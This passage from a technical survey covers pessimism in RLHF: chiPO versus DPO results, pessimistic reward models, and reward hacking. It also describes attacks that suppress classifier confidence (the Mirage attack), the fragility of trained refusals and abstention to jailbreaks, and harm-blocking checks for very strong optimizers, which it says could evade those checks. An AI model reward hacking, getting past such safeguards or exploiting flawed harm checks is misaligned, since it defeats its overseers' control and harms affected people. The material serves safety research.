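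The factor $e^{2R}$ can make the guarantee useless in practice. It is 7.4 for $R=1$ but 22,000 for $R=5$. When one answer is 5 points better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so comparisons provide little information about whether the gap is 5 points or 6. If people's preferences don't follow a single score, as when they prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no method can offer a guarantee that requires data on only one good policy.

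Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated each method's summaries above baseline ones. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\lambda$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
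| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, $\lambda=0.05$ with one epoch, DPO and χPO perform about equally. When the penalty is weak, DPO's score collapses while χPO's stays above 50 percent. But χPO's score also drops by more than 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\lambda=0.05$, so its resistance to overoptimization is limited.

### Recent tests of the two routes

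Designers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing reward model to make its scores pessimistic. Language models trained on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one. With the original reward model, leaving out the penalty led to reward hacking. If this holds more widely, designers could let a language model move far from its reference model, which a KL penalty discourages even when the move is an improvement.

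In at least one method, both approaches produce the same formula. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are far from those of the reference model's answers. It shows that this penalty matches an uncertainty penalty of the form $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, where $\phi$ is an answer's features and $\Sigma$ summarizes the reference model's. The explicit-uncertainty method for linear problems in offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of penalty.

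Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that built-in caution can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty, then trained each version further to maximize the mean score of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on math problems. Their measure of total reward hacking rose with the strength of the original penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

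This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six. The measure divides each reward by its starting value, and it fell as low as −3 million in the version with the weakest penalty, possibly because the starting accuracy was zero. The three versions' answers were almost equally varied after DPO, which counts against the proposed explanation that a strong penalty makes a model's answers less varied. The later training also used a stronger KL penalty for the more cautious versions, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

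None of these experiments compares the best versions of the two routes. Coste and colleagues came closest, but they compared ensembles only with the KL penalty, which is a weak form of built-in pessimism. Liu and colleagues used DPO as their main comparison, as did Huang and colleagues. The theory does suggest that the methods would fail differently. A chi-squared penalty restricts movement toward any rare answer, so it limits the damage from an error that every reward model shares. But that includes rare answers that all the reward models correctly rate as good, which an ensemble would allow.

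### Adversaries outside the training process

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so lowering that probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer the same but may cause the system to withhold it. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that slight changes to images can raise a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers and lower it in its right ones while every predicted label stays the same. In the worst case, a classifier that is right on 90 of 100 images would be most confident in its 10 mistakes. If it answered only the 10 images it was most confident about, every answer would be wrong, although its accuracy on all 100 would still be 90 percent.

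The adversary can also be the organization that runs the system. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution that denies service to certain people and blames the model's uncertainty. A lender, for instance, could make its model unsure about applicants from one neighborhood and then decline them as too uncertain to assess. According to a summary in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the researchers built Mirage, an attack that deliberately lowers confidence on a chosen group of inputs, to show that the threat is practical.

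The defense has two parts. First, an auditor checks the model's calibration on a reference dataset. If the model reports 60 percent confidence on a group of applicants but is right about 95 percent of them, someone may have suppressed its confidence. Second, the institution must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the reported confidence came from the deployed model. This cryptographic method proves a statement without revealing anything else, so the model stays secret.

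The audit can work only if it examines groups of similar inputs separately and the reference data include people like those affected. Separate groups are needed because an attack that lowers confidence by 35 percentage points for 1 percent of applicants changes the average over all applicants by only 0.35 points.

Built-in caution provides no confidence score to audit. If a model says "I don't know", an auditor would have to make it answer the questions it declined, as in tests of over-caution. The auditor couldn't tell from the results alone whether excessive caution was deliberate.

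Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, a form of built-in caution that attackers have tested. Researchers have studied jailbreaks, prompts that get past those refusals, for years. These refusals are triggered by danger rather than by a lack of knowledge, so the jailbreak findings may not carry over to abstention. But trained abstention is also fragile. Moon showed this by adding one line to the prompt, and Luo and colleagues showed it by rewriting a few training examples. Neither experiment searched for the most damaging change, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

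A prompt can't lower a confidence threshold that is set outside the model. But the confidence estimate often comes from a model that reads the attacker's prompt, so the attacker may be able to raise the estimate instead. A fair comparison would test built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates on the same model, giving an attacker the same access and number of attempts against each.

### Proposals for much stronger optimizers

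Some researchers have asked what would restrain an agent far better at planning than its designers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It keeps a set of the most plausible models and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across that set is highest. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe.

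For an event that has never happened, one model of the world matches the true one exactly until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. This model fits all past observations as well as the true one does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set of models it considers and avoids causing the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent very probably never causes an unprecedented event of the kind in question, even if the designers didn't think to forbid it. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

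The proofs assume that the agent's models include a correct model of the world and suitable pessimistic alternatives. The mentor must also be safe, because once the mentor has done something, it no longer counts as unprecedented. This kind of pessimism can also rule out beneficial actions because nobody has tried them.

Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate check that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. Let $P(i)$ be the initial probability of theory $i$, $P(i|Z)$ its probability after the observations $Z$, and $h_i$ the probability of harm that it predicts for the action. If $i^*$ is the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following limit holds at every step:

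$$h_{i^*}\;\le\;\max_i\frac{P(i|Z)\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

The proof uses the fact that Bayesian updating rarely lowers the true theory's probability by a large factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The fraction for the true theory is then at least $h_{i^*}$, so the maximum over all theories is also at least $h_{i^*}$.

Suppose the true theory had an initial probability of 1 percent and $\delta$ is 0.05, so the denominator is 0.0005. To keep the limit below 1 percent, no theory's $P(i|Z)h_i$ can exceed 0.000005. A theory with one chance in 100,000 of being true would therefore block any action that it predicts is certain to cause harm. A related result considers only theories that remain plausible enough and uses the worst prediction among them, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Both results require the true theory to be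 among those considered, and to use the limit, a designer also needs some idea of the true theory's initial probability.

The main objection to both proposals is that nobody can compute them at scale. They require exact probabilities for an enormous collection of theories, and then a search for the worst plausible one. A practical version would have to use approximations, probably neural networks, which would make mistakes. A strong optimizer could then find actions that look safe only because the approximate search missed the theory that predicts harm.
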